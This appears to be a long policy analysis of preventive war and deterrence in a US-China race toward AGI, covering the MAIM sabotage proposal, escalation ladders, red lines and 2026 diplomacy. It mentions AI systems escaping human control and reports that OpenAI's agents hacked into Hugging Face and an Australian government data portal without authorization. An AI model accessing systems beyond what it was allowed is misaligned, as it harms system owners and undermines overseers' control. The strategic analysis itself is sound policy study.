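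In a conflict over AI, the advantage of striking first depends on which weapons the leader would use. Nuclear planners feared surprise attack because a first strike could destroy the missiles that would otherwise hit back. A follower that bombs the leader's data centers leaves the leader's bombers and missiles intact, so the attack would do little to protect the follower's own data centers. But if the main threat is cyberattacks by the leader's AI, destroying the data centers it runs on could prevent them. Each side would then have much more reason to fear that the other will strike first, particularly if both believed that a few hours' head start could decide the outcome.

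### The RAND framework

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, give the most detailed account of when AGI might lead to preventive war. Clark quotes their four main variables from a later version:

- the kind of shift in power that a state expects
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
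- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

They expect preventive attack to be most likely when a state foresees a large shift that will leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival, and believes that force can stop its decline and would be worth the losses. Most of these conditions are beliefs, so a government could meet them all and still be wrong.

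The shift in power that leaders expect from AGI could be very large or fairly small. The pressure to attack is greatest if they expect explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and also think that the change will be fast and that the first state to get AGI will keep its advantage. A state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, but may feel it has to act now if AI improves itself and quickly changes the military balance.

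How well an attack would work depends on how AGI gets built, and a program that relies on a few huge data centers would be a more tempting target than a dispersed one. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they believed that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction and that they could prevent this by force without a general war. The main risk is escalation, because an attack that led to such a war might destroy the attackers anyway. American and Chinese leaders could reach very different conclusions about whether conflict is inevitable, since the two states have been rivals for decades without fighting a major war over it.

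Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low. They thought a state was more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes this comparison for preventive attacks, which include strikes short of war.

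If they are right, a leader that already has AGI is more likely to attack than a follower is. The leader would know what its system can do, while a follower acting earlier would have to guess. This makes a first strike by followers look less likely, but it also gives them some reason to fear the leader, and that fear raises *p* in the worked example. The public discussion of American strikes after the CNAS report probably raised it too.

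### China's options

China is the most likely follower. An open attack looks unpromising for China because American sites are many and far away, and the United States would retaliate. In the example, China's chance of gaining much from a war is probably closer to 0.3 than 0.4, or even lower.

China may not want to stop the American program. Mueller suggests that it might prefer to be a "fast follower", letting the United States reach AGI first while stealing as much of the research as possible. If Chinese leaders expect to put the technology to better use than the Americans, sabotage would be counterproductive. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. But Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, and Chinese leaders could see a private laboratory's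 AGI in the same way.

Followers would have more reason to strike first if they could do so with little loss to themselves. Mueller notes that strong defenses discourage an attack only if the attacker would lose something by trying. Otherwise, a state has little reason to hold back, even when the attack is very unlikely to succeed. Retaliation in kind may not discourage a losing state either, because it might gladly give up its own weaker AI program to disable the leader's. In the table, a covert attack worth 0.3, with a loss of 0.05 to the attacker, lowers the threshold from 67% to 56%, even though it achieves less than open war.

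A cyberattack or sabotage by insiders fits this description. But once the victim found and closed the way in, China would lose access it could have used to steal from the victim. A fast follower has to weigh delaying the leader by a few months against everything it could have copied in that time.

Pressure on Taiwan is the most powerful option and the hardest to control. It could cut off most of the new chips that American laboratories need without an attack on American soil, though China would lose its foreign chips too. China has less to lose as American restrictions tighten, because it can already buy fewer of those chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access may therefore slow China's program but also slightly weaken its reasons not to blockade Taiwan.

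A blockade would also work best early, before Chinese leaders had much evidence that they needed one, and it could start the war with the United States that a less drastic option was meant to avoid. China has reasons for wanting Taiwan that have nothing to do with AI, and Mueller points out that either side might attack the other's AI sector in a war over the island. Such an attack seems more likely to happen that way than in a war begun over AI.

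### If the United States or another nuclear power is behind

The United States would be a more dangerous follower than China because it has more ways to attack. Suppose it fell behind after a surprise Chinese breakthrough and the 0.4 in the example became 0.6. Fighting would be worth 0.4 after costs, and the threshold would fall to 22%. A strong state that is suddenly losing may strike at a level of fear that a weaker one would tolerate. This assumes that the cost of war stays at 0.2, which is surely too low for an attack on the Chinese mainland. At a cost of 0.4, the threshold would return to 67%.

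Some nuclear-armed states, such as Russia and North Korea, have no leading AI program to lose, but they may fear that the leader's AI will make their nuclear weapons useless. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the same collection as Mueller, warns that a state in this position may feel an "imperative to strike first".

In his own chapter, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to put them in this position. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed, and nobody could rehearse them realistically. AI could improve the attacker's sensors, but the defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Fearon thinks a perfect defense against missiles would be even harder,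 because a state can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. He notes that concern about American missile defenses appears to have helped push Russia to develop Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo.

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons make a weaker state very dangerous to invade or coerce. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely overthrow its government. In the example, a state with a secure arsenal would end up with more than 0.05 after losing its AI program. If the arsenal alone guaranteed it 0.2, it would have no reason to strike first. The same reasoning applies to China.

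The argument is weaker against threats that don't involve territory. A nuclear arsenal can prevent an invasion, but it may do little to stop a rival's economy or influence from growing. Fearon also admits that states might respond to AGI with dangerous changes to their nuclear forces. He thinks that a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely and that the greater risk would come from each side fearing that the other will strike first, in an intense crisis or at the start of a war.

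### The case for expecting restraint

Preventive wars between nuclear powers are hard to find. In the cases described earlier, none of the countries whose nuclear programs were attacked had nuclear weapons at the time. Great powers have also let rivals overtake them peacefully. Lee's *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* examines twelve shifts in power between 1860 and 1945 and finds that the declining state's military strategy predicted whether it went to war in most of them. States that planned to win quickly through maneuver tended to go to war, while those that expected a slow war of attrition did not.

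All twelve shifts predate the nuclear age, so they are at best a rough guide. But they suggest that a follower is most dangerous when it thinks it can cripple the leader in one quick attack. Attacks on data centers alone probably can't do that, because the delay they cause is too short. But a government that overestimated its cyber weapons might still believe it could cripple the leader.

AI progress may also be too ambiguous to start a war over. Mazarr argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify an attack, partly because there would be no obvious threshold for when to strike. Weisiger likewise thinks conflict over AGI development is unlikely. He writes that adversaries in war quickly learn to be unpredictable, which limits how much a more intelligent opponent can gain.

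Delaney is more worried. He sees a greater than 50% chance that superintelligence would give a single state a decisive strategic advantage, and thinks the inability to promise restraint creates a significant risk of war. One commenter who had studied the question put the chance below 10%. Another expected rivals to see advanced AI as a commercial product whose military uses grow gradually, more like the spread of computers than the arrival of nuclear weapons. If governments share that view, they will probably never approach the threshold in the example.

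Ambiguity could instead make war more likely. Sarah Kreps, writing in the collection from RAND and Perry World House, thinks a long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, because states may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She suggests a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Mazarr and Kreps may both be right, since uncertainty could discourage a calm government from attacking but frighten one already in a crisis into attacking.

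Mueller notes that deterrence usually works and that wars between states are exceptional, but he cites Japan's decision to start a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He advises a leading state with a nervous rival not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. The American government would struggle to follow this advice, because AI companies attract investors by promising that their technology will be transformative.

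Mueller expects wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because the harm they would cause is obvious. Smaller or deniable attacks look safer, so they are harder to prevent. With the values in the table, a follower that saw a 60% chance of losing its program would reject open war but choose a covert attack. If the leader discovered the attack and retaliated, the two could still end up in open war.

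## Can mutual threats of sabotage deter a dash for superintelligence?

A follower that fears being disabled might strike first. But a leading government may also decide not to try to dominate its rivals if it expects them to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang based their March 2025 proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on this hope.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that no major power can safely let a rival build superintelligence alone. The rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, including itself. Either way, other states have a reason to stop the project. They also have the means, because frontier AI depends on large data centers, poorly guarded laboratories and a fragile chip supply, all of which are easier to damage than to defend. A leading state that understands this should expect sabotage before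 it finishes, and hold back.

They most want to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja explain why in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (AI Frontiers, September 2025). Soon after its AI began working at machine speed, a country that started a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage, or lose control of the result.

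MAIM is both a prediction and advice. The prediction is that states will sabotage bids for dominance whether or not anyone recommends it. The advice is to keep AI programs open to attack and make the standoff safer through communication and inspections. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, urges policymakers to adopt the strategy. Even if the prediction is right, the advice could be bad, for instance if the threats led to nuclear war.

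### Three premises

In his essay for IAPS, Oscar Delaney splits the prediction into three premises, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gives each a probability, assuming that the ones above it hold:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (about 70%).
- China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
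- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM is correct as a prediction. The figures are personal judgments, and small changes to them affect the result considerably. If each were 80%, the result would be 51%. Delaney adds that the same logic applies if China leads, or if the saboteur is Russia, which has more reason to attack because it can't otherwise compete.

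Delaney counts China as losing nearly all its power if the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. That could happen if a recursion gave the United States an unbeatable lead, or if an American superintelligence escaped control. But even a superintelligence might fail to disable dozens of Chinese nuclear warheads, much as Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Chinese leaders may also not see the danger. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, and Mazarr reports that Chinese experts see no moment of strategic defeat approaching. *We're all going to die?*, a 2026 post by an international relations scholar, mentions an article by China's state security minister on the risks that American AI poses to Chinese infrastructure, but worrying about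 hacking is very different from fearing conquest. Delaney's 70% depends on his expectation that Chinese awareness will grow a great deal.

The premise that China would attack looks weakest. China would most readily use cyberattacks, which are the least likely to cause a six-month delay. Missile strikes on American soil might cause one, though barely if they hit only data centers, and they could start a nuclear war. China may also prefer to keep copying American models. On the other hand, a government that expected to lose its sovereignty would accept large risks, and the commitment problem would make American promises hard to trust. (Delaney suggests building a rule into American AI models against helping to overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that Washington would accept such a limit.) Even so, 60% seems high given the obstacles.

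Washington might back down if China threatened to attack. Delaney thinks most Americans have little interest in dominating the world and would badly want to avoid nuclear war. A China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own program, which would make a deal easier to sell. But American leaders might think that giving in looks weak, or take the threat for a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the Bloomberg columnist Kluth quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins" and compares the race to Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Each driver does best by convincing the other that he will not swerve, but they crash if both succeed.

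### Seeing a dash in time

A state can only stop a dash that it notices. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold explains why noticing one may be difficult. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centers, but new algorithms and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter just as much and are much harder to see. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Agencies also have to watch many laboratories at once, and progress may come in sudden jumps. Spying to monitor a rival looks the same as spying to steal its secrets, so closer observation could raise tensions.

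Arnold worries about two kinds of error. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a dash, or it might miss a real one. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose the chance of a dash in any year is 5%, and an agency detects 80% of real dashes but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. In 1,000 such years it would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so an alarm would be right only about 30% of the time. If the agency demanded stronger evidence, it might cut the false alarm rate to 2% but detect only half of real dashes. An alarm would then be right about 57% of the time.

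A government that thinks it would lose its independence if it failed to detect a rival's dash for superintelligence may attack on weak evidence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warn that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect talks, inspections and checks on chip locations to reduce the danger. They are right that MAIM did not create the problem, but a government that has prepared attacks and announced when it would use them is more likely to act on a false alarm than one that has ruled out such attacks.

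The two sides also disagree about how long a recursion would take. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections give months to years. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis thinks it might be over before anyone could identify it and respond. He also doubts that a recursion would have a clear beginning, because AI already speeds up its developers' research and each new model will speed it up a little more. He would rather set limits much earlier, on advanced chip production or on how much compute a country concentrates in data centers. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, but the limits would also delay some of AI's benefits.

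Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states may need earlier limits and think inspections would help enforce them. Abecassis finds this circular, because states are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. MAIM's defenders would start with ordinary espionage and add inspections later. They don't say how good the espionage would have to be until then, so Arnold's objection remains largely unanswered.

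### Would the threat outweigh the prize?

Rehman and his co-authors argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to halt its AI program. Halting means giving up the same program that sabotage could take away, so it has "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", as Hendrycks and Khoja quote them. The state might as well race, since the attack could fail.

A simple example shows when this objection holds. Let winning the race be worth 1 to a state, and being stopped by sabotage 0.3. If sabotage works with probability *q*, racing is worth

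0.3 × *q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 1 − 0.7*q*.

If holding back is also worth 0.3, the state gains by racing unless sabotage is certain to work. If holding back instead means that both countries develop AI slowly together, which is worth 0.5, sabotage deters the state when *q* is above 71%. If the attacks also hurt the state in other ways, so that being sabotaged was worth 0.1 instead of 0.3, a *q* above 56% would be enough. If sabotage only delayed the program, so that being sabotaged was still worth 0.45, *q* would have to exceed 91%.

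The last case worries Wildeford and Delaney, who doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a determined state. Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion using the standard distinction between *deterrence by denial*, which makes an act likely to fail, and *deterrence by punishment*, which threatens enough harm that even success would not be worthwhile. Strategists often consider denial more stable. Abecassis thinks sabotage would probably slow an AI program without stopping it, so the attacker would have to threaten something beyond the program, which brings a greater risk of war.

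Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even against a state that races regardless. The threat would push that state away from the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. If it fortified its program and refused to talk, other states would know that it was hostile. They add that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to something more verifiable. These benefits are real, but they slow and expose a rival rather than deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja write that the other states could then consider "sober next steps", but don't say what those might be. By then, those states may have to choose between accepting the rival's superintelligence and going to war.

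Critics also doubt that anyone would carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so even hacking an American AI project could be dangerous for China. Hendrycks and Khoja find similar American warnings reassuring, because nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid even though Washington never specified exactly what would bring a nuclear response. But rivals give up little by obeying a warning not to attack, whereas MAIM would require a rival to stop research in its own country that it may consider vital.

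### If programs become harder to damage

MAIM depends on data centers and laboratories that a rival can reach. Wildeford and Delaney expect that distributed training and underground sites could make sabotage less certain. More efficient algorithms could have the same effect. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a training run that takes 900 megawatts today would take 100 in two years, and a state could hide it far more easily. (The leader would probably keep using its large sites to build something better, so this matters most for a follower.)

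In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) leave room for carefully designed deterrence, but warn that MAIM would become dangerously unstable if projects could resist covert sabotage and hacking. The only threat left would then be missiles, which are more likely to start a war. This could happen fairly soon, because a laboratory can improve its computer security faster than it can dig a bunker.

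Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting everything would take a developer so much time and effort that it would fall behind. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, who defends MAIM, accepts that hardening and concealment would eventually weaken the standoff. He suggests that states might agree to keep their compute centralized and unfortified, or threaten to attack any large underground data center while it is under construction. An agreement would require each government to trust the other with its most valuable technology, and the threat would bring the danger of war forward by years.

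### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War, but the two differ in important ways.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What an attack destroys | Cities, and perhaps a whole society | An AI program, which its owner may rebuild |
| How visible the trigger is | Very: a missile launch | Poorly: gradual progress, much of it secret |
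| Whether the victim can retaliate | Almost certainly | Yes after sabotage; perhaps not against a superintelligence |
| Whether one failure is final | A nuclear war could be | A mistaken attack need not be; a missed dash could be |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show how much retaliation matters. In its model, a nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

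(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if that fails, and *I* is the cost of making the attempt. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, an attacker with a 90% chance of success needs a prize worth about 12. With a 10% chance, it needs one worth 910. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make waiting safe for both sides.

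In the paper's model of a race to AGI, waiting is dangerous for the follower, which ends up under the leader's control if the leader succeeds and shares the catastrophe if the leader's AI escapes control. This result assumes that AGI brings complete domination. If the follower's nuclear weapons still worked, it could risk waiting longer.

The risk of nuclear retaliation also makes MAIM harder to enforce, since a country whose data centers are bombed still has its missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja consider such objections misplaced because MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, not on retaliation. They compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear program. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and it kept enriching uranium through years of sabotage. The example shows a strong state may attack a weaker one's program, but it gives little reason to think the threat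 of attack makes the weaker state stop.

They also argue that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack, since a developer that expects sabotage is deterred whoever is responsible. That is true of deterrence by denial. But they also want to use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far, and a rival that can't identify the attacker doesn't know whose demands to meet. It might even retaliate against the wrong country.

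### Would the standoff protect followers from the leader?

MAIM allows a leader to sabotage a follower that is making its own dash, for example by starting a reckless recursion, but not one that is merely catching up. Sabotaging a follower that is catching up would widen the gap, so other states could reasonably treat it as part of a bid for dominance and sabotage the leader in return. If the leader and follower were each set back six months, a seven-month lead would still be seven months. A leader with exposed data centers would therefore have taken a serious risk of war without extending its lead.

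This restraint lasts only while the leader is vulnerable to sabotage. Mazarr points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals attack could probably block the attack and so defeat their strategy. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could reject the standoff earlier by hardening and hiding its program and threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements about what each side would tolerate.

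Whether a leader can escape sabotage depends on how quickly its rivals react. Suppose a follower needs three months to notice that the leader's AI has begun recursive self-improvement, and two more to decide and prepare. If the leader's AI can block attacks after nine months, the follower has four months to act. If it takes six months, the follower has one, and if it takes four, the follower is too late. Better secrecy would delay detection and leave the follower less time. A larger lead doesn't change this calculation by itself, but it helps the leader because the follower has weaker AI for watching or attacking it.

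A follower can make the same calculation. If it expects to have only a month to act, it has a strong reason to attack before the recursion starts, even though its evidence would be much weaker. The possibility that the leader could escape the standoff therefore makes it less stable well before anyone tries.

### Restraint, assurance and resilience

Mazarr calls his alternative *Resilient Equilibrium*. He expects AI to create a growing number of separate dangers, such as engineered diseases, attacks on infrastructure and AI systems that escape human control. Many of these would come from small groups or accidents, so sabotage between great powers would do little to prevent them.

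Mazarr's strategy has four parts. First, alongside the promises not to attack described earlier, the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. It might also cooperate with China against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Second, it would invest heavily in intelligence about AI, which Mazarr thinks will become more important than reports on foreign armies. Third, it would keep developing AI so that it never fell decisively behind. Fourth, and most important to Mazarr, it would make the whole of society more resilient through better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, disaster recovery and practice at working when systems fail. Frelinger and Mueller rely on the same kind of resilience in their AGI Rideout strategy.

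In the earlier example, Mazarr's plan would raise the value of holding back, whereas MAIM is mostly meant to raise the chance that racing fails. Some game theory supports his approach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the view they oppose as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if only the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes research that treats the race as a *trust dilemma* instead, because racing makes war and loss of control more likely for everyone. If these dangers lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, each country does better by holding back when it is more than 80% sure that the other will too. If the dangers also lower the value of a joint race from 2 to 1, being 67% sure is enough.

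Mazarr's plan still requires a lot of trust between two rivals, and parts of it could weaken that trust. American spending meant to avoid falling behind might look to Beijing like a dash, and better protection for American data centers would make a dash harder to stop. The plan also depends on superintelligence arriving gradually. Mazarr concedes that if there were one clear threshold, one or both governments might face the prospect of strategic defeat. His plan gives a country in that position no way to stop its rival.

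## How could an attack on AI infrastructure escalate, and can red lines limit it?

A government that expects strategic defeat and decides to stop its rival must choose how forcefully to act. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder with five rungs: espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattack, kinetic attack on data centers or their power plants, and broader hostilities. They want the AI powers to make such a ladder clear to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a larger one.

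### Up the ladder

The lowest level of escalation is espionage, in which spies read a developer's messages and get into its buildings and its staff's devices. The victim usually doesn't notice. If it does, it can expel diplomats, bring criminal charges and tighten security, but it is unlikely to do more, since it almost certainly spies on its rival too. The pressure to escalate comes from what the spies find. A report that the rival is months from superintelligence is a reason to act, and the spies may already have the access a saboteur would need.

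The victim of covert sabotage sees a training run that keeps failing or a model that performs worse than expected. Suppose a run stops 419 times, as one of Meta's did in 2024, and sabotage causes one of those stops. A test that catches 95% of sabotage but also flags 1% of ordinary failures would raise about five alarms, four of them false. The victim will therefore probably investigate before it retaliates. If it finds proof of sabotage, it also has to consider what else the intruder accessed. The attacker has its own reason to escalate, because damage slight enough to go unnoticed may cause little delay.

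Hendrycks and colleagues also put the theft of model weights on this rung, although theft damages nothing. A victim might treat it as ordinary spying, or as something far worse if the thief took its most advanced model. Two governments can therefore agree that an escalation ladder exists and still disagree about where a particular act belongs on it.

An open cyberattack shuts down a data center or its power supply, or deletes code. The victim soon knows about the attack, and the public probably does too, which makes it harder for the victim's leaders to do nothing. They can impose sanctions, hack the attacker back or, if people died, use force. The damage may also spread further than the attacker intended, because a power plant that serves a data center often also serves homes and hospitals.

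A missile strike is hard to mistake for anything else, usually easy to attribute, and likely to kill people. The victim can retaliate against the attacker's data centers, or against the bases and ships that launched the missiles. If it does not respond, it may invite more strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic attacks are probably unnecessary.

They reserve the top rung for attacks on many data centers at once and for threats against targets unrelated to AI. The strike model described earlier assumes that the leader attacks several dozen sites, and even that gains too little time unless the leader also stops chip production. A bombing campaign large enough to gain 10 to 15 months would therefore start at the top of the ladder, and the lower rungs are safer largely because attacks there achieve less.

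### Do cyberattacks stay below the threshold of war?

CNAS suggests that sabotage by hacking might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and past cases mostly support this. In a 2014 paper, the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness reported that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states had engaged in cyber conflict from 2001 to 2011, and that the attacks were mostly minor.

Victims of more serious cyberattacks have also shown restraint. Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with missiles, though American officials blamed it for cyberattacks on Saudi Arabia's state oil company and on American banks in the years that followed. In 2017 NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine, spread around the world and caused billions of dollars of damage. Western governments publicly blamed Russia, imposed sanctions and brought criminal charges. Albania cut diplomatic ties with Iran over a cyberattack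 in 2022 but did not ask its NATO allies to defend it.

Public opinion may help explain this restraint. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with the same effects. In 2019, Israel did bomb a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already fighting.

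None of these attacks took away a program that a nuclear power considered vital to its survival. Governments may have held back because the damage was tolerable, rather than because it was done by computer. A long campaign is also riskier than a single attack. In the earlier example, the leader had to succeed about 36 times to delay its rival by a year. If each attack independently had a 2% chance of drawing a military response, the chance of at least one response would be 52%. At 0.5% per attack, it would be about one in six. The risk from each attack would probably rise during the campaign as the victim lost patience.

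### How a mistake could lead to war

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller cites strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident. Somebody decides to fight, but that decision can be based on a mistake.

A government might blame the wrong attacker. Hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics planted clues that pointed to North Korea, but the United States later charged Russian officers with the attack. Western governments took nearly eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, longer than the present American lead in AI. The accused government may dispute even a correct accusation. In August 2026 China's foreign ministry rejected an American statement about Chinese hacking as lacking evidence, according to Sina's *外交部回应美执法部门炒作中国黑客网络攻击* (2026).

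James Fearon notes in the same collection that when a military system fails, its owner may not know whether an enemy broke in or the equipment was faulty. He thinks this could slightly favor peace if both sides have the problem, because neither can trust its own systems to carry out a complex operation. In a crisis, though, a government might mistake an ordinary failure for the start of an attack.

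AI agents could also cause escalation by hacking into infrastructure without a government's orders. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face and an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche warns that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government could assure the other that it had not ordered an attack.

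Spying can look like preparation for sabotage, because a hacker who can copy files from a network can often delete them too. The cybersecurity scholar Ben Buchanan called this the "cybersecurity dilemma" in a 2017 book. A developer that finds an intruder inside its most important training site can't be sure what the intruder planned to do next, and its government may decide to act first. MAIM's supporters and critics both want better intelligence about rival programs, but more spying would lead to more of these discoveries.

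An attack on an AI program may also disable something else. The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which also serve banks and hospitals. Classified work runs on separate systems, but an attacker may not know exactly what a site hosts. A victim that suddenly loses military services may conclude that the attacker is trying to blind it before a larger strike. If an incident affected nuclear command systems, the two countries' leaders would need to communicate quickly, the Brookings scholar Melanie Sisson explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. (VOA is funded by the US government.)

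Bombing a nuclear power's homeland is the most dangerous step, though it doesn't automatically lead to nuclear war. India and Pakistan struck each other's territory for four days in May 2025 and then stopped. Weeks later, Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers at bases deep inside Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But these attacks didn't threaten to leave the victim permanently at its enemy's mercy, as a government might fear the loss of its AI program would. Fearon argues that when the stakes are high enough, a nuclear state can counter threats by raising the risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, but an attack that seemed to endanger its arsenal would make that pledge much harder to keep.

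### What could a red line name?

A red line is of little use unless the rival can tell when it is about to cross the line and the other side can see when it has. For an AI program, a limit on compute comes closest to meeting both conditions. A one-gigawatt data center can power about 670,000 H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, these could perform roughly 7 × 10²⁶ calculations in a month, which limits the size of any training run the site could finish in that time. But an outsider can't easily tell whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. A compute limit also goes out of date as algorithms become more efficient.

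A red line could instead name a capability, such as AI that does AI research without human help. This is closer to what governments fear, but they would need the developer's test results to know when an AI had reached that capability. If progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, a red line at any one step would also look arbitrary.

Schelling argued that limits in war hold best when they are simple and conspicuous, such as a river or a ban on one type of weapon. A ban on bombing data centers would meet this standard, since nobody can confuse a missile strike with a software fault. A ban on "serious" cyberattacks would not, because the two sides would argue about which attacks were serious and who carried them out. Neither ban would slow a rival's AI program, so a country with an AI lead that wanted to keep the option of attacking might refuse both.

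Past attempts to set red lines for cyberattacks have had mixed results. In June 2021 President Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that hackers should leave alone. Within weeks a Russian-speaking criminal gang attacked Kaseya, a software company, and through it up to 1,500 businesses. The White House could not easily treat this as Putin crossing the line, because it had no public proof that he had ordered the attack.

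India and Pakistan adopted a narrower rule in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, despite several rounds of fighting. The United States and China could exchange lists of data centers. But each would have to disclose where its compute was, and would probably suspect a secret program if it later found a site missing from the other's list.

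### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither government appears to have publicly named a level of compute or a capability that would lead it to attack. China also seems not to have responded officially to the CNAS report. On 9 September 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged the United States to cooperate on AI, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国外交部* (2026). She was answering an American accusation that six Chinese companies had distilled American models.

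A commentary in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, responded that both countries are nuclear powers and said China would not let the "fantasy" of strikes succeed. It also warned that such ideas could become official policy, because people move between CNAS and the government. It did not threaten any particular response.

Hu Xijin, former editor of the Global Times, wrote in a social media post on 4 September that China should treat an attack on its data centers as a declaration of war. China should then strike American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific region, as well as the United States itself, as United Daily News' *胡錫進* (2026) reports. He suggested striking the United States with intercontinental missiles carrying conventional warheads. American officers could not tell such a missile from a nuclear one in flight, so they might respond as if it were nuclear. Hu speaks for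 himself, and he argued that a firm stance would make war less likely.

On 25 September, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which it calls "super intelligence", and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both the next day but used the term "AI". The White House gave no starting date for the channel. It also left unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

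In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue with China should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent's unauthorized access to the other country's websites would be a likely reason to send a warning. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning.

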